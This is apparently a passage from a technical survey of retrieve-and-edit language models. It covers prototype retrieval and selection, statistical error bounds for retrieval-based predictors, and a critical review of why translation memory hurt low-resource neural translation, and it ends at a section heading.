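Judging a retriever requires an editor, which must itself be trained with a retriever. Training both together would mean summing over the whole training set at every step. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore judge each retriever using an imaginary ideal editor, which they call the oracle editor, $p^*$. It receives the retrieved example $(x', y')$ but not the request $x$. It gives each output a probability equal to how often that output is right among the requests that retrieve this example.

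Suppose four requests retrieve the same stored function, and their correct outputs are A, A, B and C. The oracle editor gives A a probability of 1/2 and B and C a probability of 1/4 each, so the average log-probability of the correct output is −1.04. If all four correct outputs were A, the average would be 0, the maximum. This score, $\mathcal{L}^*$, is therefore higher when a retriever matches requests that have the same correct output to the same example.

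Computing $\mathcal{L}^*$ directly is impractical, but there is a usable lower bound. Take any encoder that turns a request into a random vector $v$, and any decoder that turns $v$ into an output. Encoding the retrieved request $x'$ and decoding the result is one way of predicting $y$ from the retrieved example. On average, it can't do better than the oracle editor, which is the best possible predictor from that information. The prediction involves an average over $v$, which the evidence lower bound handles in the same way as it did for the edit vector. It draws $v$ from the encoding of the actual request $x$ and subtracts a penalty for the difference between the two encodings:

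$$\mathcal{L}^* \ge \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p(v \mid x)}\left[\log p(y \mid v)\right]}_{\text{reconstruction}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\text{KL}\left(p(v \mid x) \,\|\, p(v \mid x')\right)\right]}_{\text{discrepancy}}$$

The reconstruction term measures how well the decoder recovers the output from the request's own vector, and the retriever has no effect on it. The discrepancy term measures how much the encodings of the request and the retrieved request differ, so the best retriever minimizes this term.

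With von Mises-Fisher noise, the discrepancy becomes an ordinary distance. Let the two encodings have directions $\mu$ and $\mu'$ and the same concentration $\kappa$. Their normalising constants are equal and cancel, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is $\kappa(\mu - \mu')^\top v$. The average of $v$ under the first encoding is $A_d(\kappa)\mu$, where $A_d(\kappa)$ is again the average cosine between a sample and $\mu$. Substituting this gives

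$$\text{KL} = \kappa A_d(\kappa)\,(1 - \mu^\top \mu') = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa A_d(\kappa)\,\|\mu - \mu'\|^2$$

The last step holds because both directions have length 1. Under this bound, the best retriever always returns the stored request with the nearest vector.

The KL divergence never exceeds $2\kappa A_d(\kappa)$, because two directions can't be further apart than opposite. To train the encoder and decoder, Hashimoto and colleagues replace the discrepancy with a worst-case constant of this kind, which leaves only the reconstruction term to optimise. In practice, they train a network to predict each output from a noisy encoding of its request. They then discard the decoder, look up nearest neighbours among the encoded requests, and train a separate editor on the examples this search returns.

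Because of the noise, the vector lands in a slightly different place each time, so the decoder has to give good outputs over a small region around each request's vector. Vectors for requests with very different outputs therefore need to be far apart. But the pressure to separate them is indirect, because the worst-case constant has replaced the only term that involved the retrieved example. The real editor also reads the request, so it may be able to use examples that the oracle editor could not.

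Hashimoto and colleagues tested the retriever on code completion, with a training set of 76,000 Python functions. The system sees a function's description, name, arguments and the code so far, and has to predict the next tokens. They compared three retrievers with no editing afterwards:

| Retriever | BLEU | Average run of correct tokens | Longest run of correct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict the output | 29.9 | 4.7 | 13.5 |
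| Trained to reproduce the input | 29.8 | 4.1 | 12.3 |
| Bag of words | 23.1 | 3.4 | 9.8 |

The bag-of-words retriever compares inputs by the words they contain. The input-trained retriever has the same architecture as the task-trained one, but its decoder is trained to reproduce the request, without using the code. The input-trained retriever accounts for 6.7 of the 6.8 BLEU points between the bottom and top rows. Most of the gain therefore came from a learned representation of the input, and training on outputs added almost nothing.

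The other two measures are more favourable to task training. It accounts for 0.6 of the 1.3-token gain in the average run, and for 1.2 of the 3.7-token gain in the longest. These differences are small, and the comparison has no error bars. The comparison also doesn't show whether the task-trained retriever would keep its advantage after editing, since an editor might correct the weaker retriever's mistakes.

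### Keeping a small set of prototypes

These retrievers search the whole training set. He and colleagues suspected that most of it was redundant. A single sentence such as "I ordered a burger with fries" could be the prototype for many reviews that describe an order. They replace the uniform choice of prototype with learned probabilities $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, one for each stored sentence, and give these a Dirichlet prior:

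$$p(\theta) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{N} \theta_k^{\alpha - 1}$$

When $\alpha$ is below 1, the prior favours distributions that concentrate on a few sentences. The model's estimate of $\theta_k$ is proportional to $\alpha + c_k$, where $c_k$ is the expected number of training sentences that use sentence $k$ as their prototype. After training, He and colleagues keep only the most probable sentences, which together hold 90% of the total probability.

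Suppose there are 1,000 stored sentences, ten of which each serve as the prototype for 100 others, and the system keeps enough sentences to reach 90% of the total weight. With $\alpha = 0.1$, those ten have a combined weight of 1,001 out of 1,100, or 91%, so the system can drop the other 990. With $\alpha = 10$, the same ten have only 1,100 out of 11,000, or 10%, so the system has to keep 890 sentences.

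He and colleagues tested this on image captions from the MSCOCO dataset and on two sets of Yelp reviews. The rows with no prototypes are ordinary language models:

| Dataset | Prototypes kept | Perplexity | Test sentences per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (40,000) | None | 20.0 | 3,714 |
| | 25 | 18.9 | 388 |
| | 778 | 18.6 | 313 |
| | 22,000 | 19.2 | 217 |
| Yelp (1.5 million) | None | 74.7 | 236 |
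| | 77 | 63.6 | 157 |
| | 1,500 | 61.9 | 107 |
| | 31,000 | 63.2 | 95 |
| Yelp (17 million) | None | 34.2 | 272 |
| | 2,000 | 30.2 | 108 |
| | 5,500 | 30.3 | 98 |

Keeping more prototypes didn't reliably help. On the captions, 25 prototypes gave most of the improvement, and 22,000 did worse than 25.

The editor of Guu and colleagues keeps all 17 million sentences and processed 0.1 sentences per second in the same test. He and colleagues report that their model reduces memory use and increases speed by more than a thousandfold each compared with that editor. But the older program spent much of its time computing edit distances to every training sentence, and He and colleagues note that a better implementation could be faster. Their own model is still slower than an ordinary language model, by a factor of 2.5 on the largest dataset and 12 on the captions with 778 prototypes.

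The retriever needs a probability for every candidate, and 17 million candidates were too many to handle in memory, so He et al. started from a random sample of 100,000 sentences. Sampling reduced the store by a factor of 170, and learning reduced it by a further factor of 50.

The version with 2,000 prototypes reached a perplexity of 20.2 when mixed with an ordinary language model. The editor of Guu and colleagues had a published perplexity of 26.9 when mixed in the same way, and He and colleagues got 31.2 when they ran its code. Part of the difference may come from their tighter estimate of likelihood.

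A small set of prototypes can't provide a close neighbour for every sentence. On the largest dataset, the most likely prototype had an average BLEU of 10.5 (out of 100) against the target sentence, compared with 6.6 for a randomly chosen one. When He and colleagues cut the prototypes for the medium Yelp dataset from 31,000 to 1,500, sentences shared 31.3% fewer nouns with their prototypes, but only 11.5% fewer determiners such as "the". For example, the larger set matched a sentence praising the best corned beef hash with another about corned beef hash, while the smaller set matched it with "the chicken satay is the best i 've ever had".

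When the set is small, the prototype therefore provides a sentence pattern more than a draft. Most of the improvement on captions didn't depend on finding a close neighbour, which complicates the usual explanation of why editing models succeed.

He and colleagues also compared their method with a simpler one, which grouped the training captions into 778 clusters and kept the most central caption from each. The editor that used the clustered captions had a perplexity of 19.5, against 18.6 with the learned set of 778. The editor with the clustered captions also used the older training objective with fixed neighbourhoods, so the difference isn't due only to the choice of captions.

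### Pairs that cover the target together

A single prototype may not be enough, even when the training set contains every part of the target. For the command "look and walk twice", the stored command "look and run twice" has the right structure but doesn't contain "walk", so the editor would have to produce that word from its own vocabulary. Akyürek and colleagues give the editor a second prototype, the one-word command "walk". Together, the two prototypes cover the target, meaning that each of its words appears in at least one of them.

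Let $t$ be the target and $a$ and $b$ the two prototypes. Write $t \setminus a$ for the tokens of $t$ that don't occur in $a$, and $[t \setminus a]$ for the same tokens in their original order. A long-short pair has to meet four conditions:

$$\text{lev}(t, a) < \delta, \quad |t \setminus a| > 0, \quad \text{lev}([t \setminus a], b) < \delta, \quad |t \setminus a \setminus b| = 0$$

Here $\text{lev}$ is edit distance and $\delta$ is a threshold. The first prototype must be close to the target but lack at least one of its tokens. The second must be close to the part of the target that the first lacks, and every target token must appear in at least one of the two. In the example, removing the words of "look and run twice" from the target leaves exactly "walk". The second prototype is usually shorter, hence the name.

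In these experiments, each training example also includes the correct output, which for a command is a sequence of actions. The prototype "walk" therefore comes with the action for walking, and the editor can copy both.

In a long-long pair, both prototypes are close to the target:

$$\text{lev}(t, a) < \delta, \quad \text{lev}(t, b) < \delta, \quad |t \,\Delta\, a| = 1, \quad |t \setminus a \setminus b| = 0$$

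The symbol $\Delta$ stands for the tokens that occur in one sequence but not the other, so the target and the first prototype differ by exactly one token. The two prototypes must also differ from each other by one token. For example, if we ignore the actions, the target "look left and walk" could have the prototypes "look and walk" and "look and walk left". Coverage ensures that the prototypes together contain every word in the target, but the editor still has to learn how to arrange the words, because the second prototype attaches "left" to "walk" instead of "look".

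Akyürek and colleagues use long-short pairs for a test in which "jump" appears in only one training command and the model has to use it in longer ones. They use long-long pairs for a test in which the model has to interpret "walk around right" after seeing phrases such as "walk around left" and "walk right". Considering every pair would square the size of the search, so in these tests they sample up to ten first prototypes for each target and up to three second prototypes for each of those.

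These rules are designed by hand, and Akyürek and colleagues suggest that a future model could learn which groups of prototypes to use. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) also uses coverage to choose examples for prompts. It picks them one at a time, giving priority to those with relevant words that the earlier picks lack.

### Drawing prototypes to generate from

In training, the target determines which prototypes are suitable. To generate something new, the system needs another way to choose them.

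The simplest rule is deterministic. Hashimoto and colleagues always take the nearest stored example, so the same request always leads to the same prototype.

Guu and colleagues have no request to match, so they draw prototypes uniformly from the training set. Different prototypes can lead to different sentences even if the decoder always writes the most probable next word, whereas an ordinary language model decoding this way would write the same sentence every time. Akyürek and colleagues rely on this in the "jump" test. They decode with beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial outputs at each step instead of drawing words at random. The variety comes from the prototypes and from dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), which they leave on during generation.

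Uniform sampling also preserves the imbalances of the training set. In Akyürek and colleagues' data on word forms, only 16 of the 1,000 training examples are in the past or future tense. A uniform draw would pick one of them 1.6% of the time, which is a problem if the goal is to generate more examples of those tenses.

Between these two rules lies temperature-weighted sampling, in which better matches are more likely but not certain. He and colleagues' retriever computes a score $h_k$ for how well stored sentence $k$ suits a given sentence, and chooses it with probability

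$$q_k = \frac{e^{h_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose three candidates score 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4:

| Temperature | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 32% | 24% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the rule becomes deterministic, and at very high temperatures it becomes uniform. He et al. tried temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and chose 0.3, and they found that the setting was critical for keeping early training stable. The retriever requires a sentence to match against, so they use it in training and to estimate likelihood, but to generate from scratch, their model draws prototypes according to the learned probabilities $\theta$.

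Whichever rule a system uses, the prototypes it draws should resemble those used to train the editor. In training, for example, a long first prototype is usually paired with a short second one, which only has to supply what the first lacks. For generation, Akyürek and colleagues treat any two training examples as a compatible pair, so a uniform draw would often combine two long commands. The editor's output may then be poor, because its training included few or no such pairs.

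They therefore compute the mean and standard deviation of prototype length in the training pairs, separately for first and second prototypes. During generation, they accept a prototype only if it is shorter than the mean plus one standard deviation for its position. For example, if second prototypes averaged three tokens in training, with a standard deviation of two, a command of five or more tokens could not be a second prototype. Long-long pairs need this limit less, because their two prototypes must differ by one token in generation as well as in training.

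Length is a rough test of similarity. The limit sets no minimum, so "walk" and "run" would pass as a pair even though neither has a structure the other could fit into. A system that generates training data can at least reject an unsuitable pair and draw another, but one answering a request is limited to whatever its training set holds for that request.

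## Statistical theory and its test in low-resource translation

How much a thin store hurts depends on how far the retriever has to reach for its neighbours. Statisticians have long studied this problem in kernel density estimation, the method to which Guu and colleagues compare their model. For $n$ data points in $d$ dimensions, the estimate is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x - x_i)$$

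where $K_h$ is a bump of width $h$. Its error has two parts. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the estimates from many possible training sets, and variance measures how much the estimate changes from one training set to another. For a smooth density, the squared bias grows as $h^4$ and the variance shrinks as $1/(nh^d)$. Wide bumps blur real detail, while narrow ones depend too much on where a few points happened to fall.

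In a retrieve-and-edit model, the editor's distribution $p(x \mid x')$ replaces the kernel $K_h$, and the neighbourhood threshold limits its width. A fixed kernel treats all changes of the same size alike, whereas an editor can learn that "drama" often becomes "price" and that "not" seldom disappears. This should reduce bias, but the editor must learn these patterns from the same data, which adds variance that the classical formula leaves out.

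### Neighbourhood size, bias and variance

Suppose the true probability that "The food is not worth the" continues with "price" is 0.40. We estimate it by taking the $k$ most similar stored contexts and counting how many continued with "price". In the $i$-th most similar context, the probability is $0.40 - 0.01i$, so each neighbour is a slightly worse guide than the one before. If the store then loses three-quarters of its contexts, the $i$-th neighbour is about as far away as the $4i$-th used to be. The expected squared errors, in thousandths, are:

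| Store | Neighbours used | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0.1 | 237.9 | 238.0 |
| Full | 10 | 3.0 | 22.5 | 25.5 |
| Full | 17 | 8.1 | 12.4 | 20.5 |
| Full | 30 | 24.0 | 5.9 | 29.9 |
| Quarter | 7 | 25.6 | 25.1 | 50.7 |
| Quarter | 10 | 48.4 | 13.4 | 61.8 |

The best number of neighbours is 17 with the full store and 7 with the quarter store, where the smallest possible error is 2.5 times as large. If the system keeps using ten neighbours with the quarter store, its squared bias rises sixteenfold while its variance falls. For this simple estimator, then, the added error from a smaller store comes from bias if the number of neighbours stays the same.

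The number of dimensions also matters. For a function with smoothness $\alpha$ in $d$ dimensions, the best achievable squared error from $n$ examples shrinks as $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. With $\alpha = 1$, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many examples in one dimension and 64 times as many in ten. In *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026) proved that a pretrained transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can reach this rate by weighting the examples in its input with a kernel and fitting a polynomial to them. A network that takes neighbouring examples as input can therefore behave like a kernel method, but the proof concerns numerical regression and doesn't show that trained text editors work this way.

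### Bounds for predictors that use neighbours

Basu, Rawat and Zaheer (2022), in *Generalization Properties of Retrieval-based Models*, analysed two kinds of classifier. The first fits a small new model to the retrieved neighbours of each test input. The analysis assumes local regularity, meaning that within distance $r$ of any input, a simple function does almost as well as a complex one. Let $N(r,\delta)$ be a number of neighbours that all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs have within that distance. Leaving out some smaller terms, the bound has the form

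$$\text{excess loss} \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon_{\mathcal X} + \varepsilon_{\text{loc}} + M(r) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{N(r,\delta)}}$$

Excess loss is the loss beyond that of the best function in the complex class. The two $\varepsilon$ terms are the added loss from using simple local functions, $M(r)$ is the added loss from learning from examples up to $r$ away, and $C$ depends on how complex the local model is. A larger radius $r$ increases the first three terms and reduces the last.

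On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 image categories, a small network fine-tuned on each test image's neighbours reached 82.78% accuracy, compared with 65.80% for the same network with ordinary training. The retriever used features from ALIGN, a separately trained image model, so the gain may not come from local fitting alone.

The second kind of classifier is closer to an editor, since a single trained model reads the input and its neighbours together. With $n$ training examples and $|\mathcal Y|$ possible labels, the gap between its training loss and its true loss is at most about

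$$\frac{C_1\left(1 + \log^{3/2}(\sqrt2\, n|\mathcal Y|)\right)}{\sqrt n} + C_2 \sqrt{\frac{\log(n/\delta)}{N(r,\delta/n)}} + C_3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The middle term shrinks only if the number of neighbours grows faster than $\log n$. An editor that conditions on one prototype has one neighbour no matter how large its training set is, so the theorem gives it no useful guarantee. The theorem also covers only kernel classifiers, not neural networks that generate text.

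Basu, Rawat and Zaheer (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-dependent Retrieval-Augmented Models*, extended the theory to a retriever and predictor that learn together. The retriever picks one item from a store of size $|\mathcal I|$, with probabilities that depend on a learned score. The excess loss then splits into three parts: the error from having limited training data, the retriever's error and the predictor's error. The last of these includes the term

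$$c\,|\mathcal I|^{-\gamma}\, e^{\ell_{\max}}$$

where $\ell_{\max}$ is a cap on the loss. This term rests on an assumption about the store, namely that for every input it holds at least one item from which a smooth function can predict the output probabilities to within $c\,|\mathcal I|^{-\gamma}$. If $\gamma$ is 1/2, cutting the store to a quarter doubles the term. Other terms increase with $\log|\mathcal I|$, because a larger store also offers more wrong items to choose from, but they increase slowly.

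The theory's second assumption is that similar retrieved items lead to similar losses, apart from a component that depends only on the input. This is doubtful if an editor's retriever compares sentences by shared words, because two prototypes that differ only by "not" would be rated almost identical but could lead to opposite outputs.

The retriever and the predictor can partly substitute for each other. In a question-answering test that used Wikipedia for retrieval, a small predictor with a large retriever answered 40.1% of questions correctly and handled 800 queries per second. A large predictor with a small retriever answered 38.8% correctly and handled 135 queries per second.

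Some quantities in these bounds are easy to measure, such as the numbers of training examples, stored items, and neighbours within a given distance of each test input. Researchers could estimate $\gamma$ indirectly by keeping the predictor fixed, varying the store and fitting a curve to the held-out loss. But the local-regularity terms and the smoothness of the true function depend on an unknown distribution. The 2022 analysis also assumes that each input has one correct label, whereas a sentence can have many good translations. The bounds are therefore more useful for showing whether error should rise or fall than for predicting its size.

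### Distant neighbours and wrong neighbours

Recent work separates two ways in which retrieved examples can mislead. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, studied a frozen model that retrieves $n$ labelled examples from a store of $m$ and predicts one of two classes. Treating the model as a majority vote among the neighbours, they bound its excess error by

$$\varepsilon + C \max\left\{2L\left(\frac{2n}{m}\right)^{\alpha},\; \sqrt{\frac{8(\beta+2)}{n}}\right\}^{\beta+1}$$

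$\alpha$ and $L$ describe how smoothly the stored labels vary between neighbouring inputs, and $\beta$ is larger when fewer inputs lie near the decision boundary. The first term in the maximum is the error from distant neighbours, which grows by a factor of $4^\alpha$ when the store shrinks to a quarter of its size. The second is the noise from having only $n$ votes. A larger store helps only while the first term is larger than the second. In a simulation with 64 retrieved examples, the error fell sharply as the store grew, then levelled off as the store neared the predicted scale of about 512 examples.

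The term $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the share of inputs for which the stored labels are a poor guide to the right answer. A larger store doesn't remove it, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method using only the store can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon/2$. They illustrate this with sentiment ratings by people who often disagreed. Retrieving similar sentences from a person's own ratings predicted that person's judgements much better than picking from those ratings at random. Retrieving from everyone's ratings eventually did worse than random picking.

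Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, analyze a linear regression model that trains on $m$ examples of its own task and $n$ retrieved examples, which come from the wrong task with probability $\delta$. Correct retrieval reduces the variance term of the error from $\sigma^2 d/(m-d-1)$ to $\sigma^2 d/(m+n-d-1)$, where $d$ is the number of coefficients and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Retrieving from the wrong task adds at least $(n/(m+n))^2\Delta^2$ to the error, where $\Delta$ is the distance to the nearest wrong task. With 100 examples of its own, 300 retrieved, 20 coefficients, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\Delta^2 = 4$, correct retrieval lowers the error by 0.20 and a failure adds at least 2.25. At these values, retrieval does more harm than good if it fails more than about 9% of the time.

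They also consider neighbours that get noisier with rank, with the noise in the $i$-th growing as $i^q$. An estimator that weights all $n$ neighbours equally has a bias that grows as $n^{2q}$, even if every neighbour comes from the right task. Weighting them by reliability removed the problem in simulations. For a frozen model under the same kind of noise, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, derive an upper limit on how many retrieved examples are useful. Biau and Boyer, in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, derive the best gate for deciding, for each query, how much to trust the neighbours over the model's own prediction.

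### Borrowing from similar contexts

Smoothing in language models has the same structure. A model that has seen a context only a few times has poor estimates of what comes next, and it can improve them by borrowing from similar contexts. Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, suppose that a model has seen a context $n$ times, that $d$ words could follow, and that a similar context has a known next-word distribution within KL divergence $\Delta$ of the right one. They mix the two estimates and prove that the expected KL error is at most

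$$\min\left(\frac{d-1}{2n},\; \Delta\right)$$

apart from a smaller correction to the first term. Suppose $d$ is 101 and $\Delta$ is 0.2. With 400 observations, the context's own counts give 0.125 and the neighbour is no help. With 100 observations, the counts give 0.5 and the neighbour reduces the bound to 0.2.

In practice, the model must also estimate the neighbour's distribution from $n_0$ observations of $d_0$ possible words. The second term then becomes $\Delta + \log(1 + d_0/n_0) + \log 2$. Balasundaram and colleagues summarise the result as roughly $\min(d/n,\, \Delta + d_0/n_0)$, but this omits the constant $\log 2$, or 0.69. With the constant included, the theorem guarantees a benefit only for contexts with fewer than about 0.7 observations per possible next word.

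The experiments used models that predict each word of Wikipedia text from the previous one. Borrowing from 50 similar words cut perplexity from about 700 to 520 when the original model used a crude form of smoothing. With Kneser-Ney smoothing, a much stronger classical method, perplexity fell only from about 310 to 295.

In this theory, neighbours are most valuable when a model has little data of its own. Neural translation produced the opposite result.

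### The reversal in translation

*Rethinking Translation Memory Augmented Neural Machine Translation* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses JRC-Acquis, a collection of European Union law with about 700,000 sentence pairs per language pair. The system searches the source side of a translation memory, ranks the matches by length-adjusted edit distance, and gives the translation model the five best sentence pairs. With all the data, retrieval raised German-to-English BLEU from 60.83 to 63.76. When the system trained on and retrieved from only a random quarter of the data, retrieval lowered BLEU from 54.54 to 53.92. Another group had noticed the same reversal in 2021.

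Hao and colleagues report single runs, so a drop of 0.62 points could be chance. But with a quarter of the data, retrieval lowered the score in all four translation directions they tried, by between 0.62 and 1.30 points. With all the data, it raised the scores by between 1.18 and 3.16 points. Retrieval with a quarter of the data also lowered the score in each of five other German-English domains. The average across those domains fell from 33.51 to 32.02, and the largest loss was in medical text, from 47.62 to 43.53.

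Their explanation is that retrieval lowers bias but raises variance, and that variance does more damage when data are scarce. To test it, they use a decomposition from Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*. Let $P_0$ put all its probability on the correct next word, and let $P$ be the prediction of a model trained on a random training set. The expected cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct word, splits into

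$$\mathbb{E}[H(P_0, P)] = \underbrace{\text{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, \bar P)}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(\bar P \,\|\, P)]}_{\text{variance}}$$

where $\bar P$ is the normalised geometric mean of the predictions over training sets. Suppose there are two possible words, and models from two training sets give the correct one probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Their average loss is 0.916. The geometric mean gives each word 0.5, so the squared bias is $\log 2$, or 0.693, and the variance is the remaining 0.223.

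Hao and colleagues' variance formula swaps the two arguments of the KL divergence. In the example, this gives a variance of 0.193 instead of 0.223. They find the squared bias by subtracting the variance from the loss, so the swap changes how the loss is split between squared bias and variance but not the total.

They estimated variance and squared bias for two designs. In the single-encoder design, one encoder reads the source sentence and the retrieved pairs as one input. Retrieval raised this design's variance from 0.2088 to 0.2263 and lowered its squared bias from 1.9519 to 1.7500. The dual-encoder design, which reads the source sentence and the retrieved pairs separately, showed the same pattern.

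### Three remedies

Hao and colleagues then tried to reduce the variance. They treat the retrieved pairs as a random draw, so a system that uses only one draw gives a noisy estimate of the sum over everything the retriever might return.

The first remedy gives the model one retrieved pair at a time. Each training pass includes every sentence six times, once with each of the five best pairs and once with none. The second remedy runs this model separately with each of the five pairs and averages the predicted probabilities for the next word. If the pairs were independent draws, averaging would divide the variance due to the choice of pair by five. The third remedy replaces the equal weights with learned ones that depend on the source sentence, the translation so far and the retrieved pair.

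For German to English with the dual encoder, the results were:

| System | Variance | Squared bias | Total loss | BLEU, quarter of data | BLEU, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.1573 | 1.9992 | 2.1565 | 54.54 | 60.83 |
| Five pairs together | 0.2168 | 1.8460 | 2.0628 | 53.92 | 63.76 |
| One pair | 0.1944 | 1.9369 | 2.1313 | 54.03 | 63.34 |
| Equal average over five | 0.1918 | 1.9395 | 2.1313 | 53.77 | 63.01 |
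| Learned weighting | 0.1814 | 1.9137 | 2.0951 | 55.36 | 64.29 |

Averaging barely changed the variance, probably because most of it comes from differences between trained models, not from the choice of pair. Only the learned weighting beat the system without retrieval at both data sizes in all four directions. In the five other domains, it averaged 35.05 with a quarter of the data, compared with 33.51 without retrieval.

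However, Hao and colleagues fine-tuned the whole learned-weighting model, not just the weights, on 90% of the validation data, and they don't report giving the other systems this extra training. For JRC-Acquis, this added only about 1% to the quarter-size training set. But the Koran translation domain had only about 4,460 training pairs in this setting, and fine-tuning added 1,800 more. Learned weighting also gained the most over equal averaging in this domain, from 14.87 to 16.59, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

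### Higher variance or a thinner store?

The measured variance doesn't explain the reversal well. Retrieval lowered the total loss in both designs, from 2.1607 to 1.9763 with the single encoder and from 2.1565 to 2.0628 with the dual encoder. In the single encoder, squared bias fell by more than eleven times as much as variance rose. If variance caused the worse translations, its rise should have outweighed the fall in squared bias, at least in models trained on little data.

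The models in this analysis were probably trained on little data. Hao and colleagues describe splitting the training set into parts and training a model on each. They stopped training after 30,000 steps, the same limit they give for the quarter-data comparison. Their listed settings are one part and four repeats, which taken literally means training four times on the full set, but four quarter-size parts fit their description better.

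The remedies don't support a simple link between variance and BLEU either. With a quarter of the data, equal averaging had a lower variance than using five pairs together but also a slightly lower BLEU. Total loss doesn't reliably predict BLEU either, since the system with the lowest loss scored below the one without retrieval. One possible reason is that the loss measures each prediction with the correct previous words supplied, whereas a working system continues from its own output, so a phrase wrongly copied from a retrieved translation could cause errors in the rest of the sentence. The decomposition can't test this conjecture.

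The competing explanation is that the smaller store had worse matches. Using a quarter of the data shrinks the store along with the training set, and the theory predicts more error when neighbours are more distant. Hao and colleagues provide some evidence for this in a separate test, in which they kept the models trained on a quarter of the data and enlarged only the store, to half, three-quarters and then all of the data. BLEU rose as the store grew for all the retrieval systems. The trained parameters stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from better matches.

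The two explanations also overlap. If each model in the variance estimate retrieved only from its own quarter of the data, one model might find a close match for a test sentence while another found none. Their predictions would then differ, and the variance estimate would include the effect of having few examples to retrieve.

Separating the causes would require varying the training set and the store independently. One test is to enlarge the store for a model trained on a quarter of the data. The other, which Hao and colleagues don't report, is to train a model on all the data but have it retrieve from only a quarter of it. If that model also did worse than one without retrieval, a small store would be enough to cause the reversal. If it did better, the small training set would have to be part of the explanation.

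## Measurements on held-out text

A language model has no source sentence to translate, so its perplexity on held-out text is a more direct measure of how much stored examples help. Guu and colleagues measured perplexity in 2017 on Yelp restaurant reviews and on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which covers more general text. They replaced names with category labels such as "person", and every word outside the 10,000 most frequent with a single placeholder. Both steps make the text easier to predict, so comparing their perplexities with those of later models would be misleading.

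One baseline for the editor was a neural language model with the same architecture as the editor's decoder. Other baselines mixed this language model with two simpler ones. The first draws sentences from the training set without changing them. The second is a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four.

| Model | Yelp | Billion Word |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 56.55 | 78.36 |
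| Neural language model | 39.03 | 55.15 |
| Neural model + unchanged training sentences | 38.09 | 50.97 |
| Neural model + 5-gram model | 37.31 | 47.47 |
| Editor, κ = 25 | 27.41 | 48.92 |
| Editor, κ = 0 | 26.87 | 48.76 |

Both editor rows include the neural language model as a fallback, with a weight of 0.1. Compared with the neural model alone, the better editor cut perplexity by 31% on Yelp and 12% on Billion Word. On Billion Word, the mixture of neural and 5-gram models had lower perplexity than the editor.

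The row with unchanged training sentences helps to separate retrieval from editing, because those sentences can only help when a test sentence exactly repeats one of them. On Yelp, they lower perplexity by less than 1 point, compared with 12 for the editor, so nearly all of the gain depends on editing. On Billion Word, they lower it by 4.2 points, compared with 6.4 for the editor. Some Billion Word test sentences must therefore be exact repeats, at least after names and rare words are replaced, and the editor can predict these well by copying the matching training sentence.

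The editor's advantage came mainly from test sentences that resembled a training sentence. On Yelp, where 70% of test sentences are within Jaccard distance 0.5 of a training sentence, the editor gave many sentences a much higher probability than the neural model did. The 5-gram model did not show this pattern. Billion Word has far fewer close matches, which is consistent with the editor's smaller gain there.

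The size of the Yelp gain is uncertain. When He and colleagues ran the editor's code, they got a perplexity of 31.2, only 9% below that of their own ordinary language model.

On Yelp, the editor does better at κ = 0, where the edit vector's direction is random, by about 0.02 nats per word, or 0.24 nats for a 12-word sentence. But the likelihood bound subtracts a penalty of about half a nat per sentence for the more informative vector. That vector therefore seems to have helped the editor a little, but by less than the penalty.

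### Human ratings of the edited sentences

Guu and colleagues also collected 400 human evaluations of generated sentences. Raters judged whether each sentence was grammatical and scored how plausible it would be in the corpus on a scale of 1 to 3. Lowering the sampling temperature of an ordinary language model, so that it samples its most likely words more often, makes its sentences more grammatical but shorter and more generic.

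Without such adjustment, the editor's sentences were about as grammatical and plausible as those of the language model at its best temperature. They were also much more diverse, as measured by the entropy of their word frequencies. A simpler system that replaced words in training sentences with synonyms produced plausible but less grammatical text, and it could not have generated any of the test sentences.

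In another test, Guu and colleagues repeatedly applied random edits to a sentence and asked people how much the meaning changed at each step. Only 1% of the edits led to an unrelated sentence. For comparison, they tested a variational autoencoder, which encodes the whole sentence as a vector, and altered that vector slightly before decoding. The autoencoder often repeated the sentence exactly, and when it changed the sentence, the result was as likely to be unrelated as not.

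Another experiment tested whether an edit vector has the same effect on different sentences by computing it from one pair of sentences and applying it to a third. For example, a vector for changing "is" to "was" turned "he comes home tired and happy" into "he came home happy and tired". Depending on the type of change, the correct sentence was among the editor's ten most likely outputs 24% to 79% of the time, compared with 3% to 15% for a random vector. The vector can therefore control an edit when it is computed without noise, even though the noisy version did not improve perplexity.

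### Letting stored contexts vote

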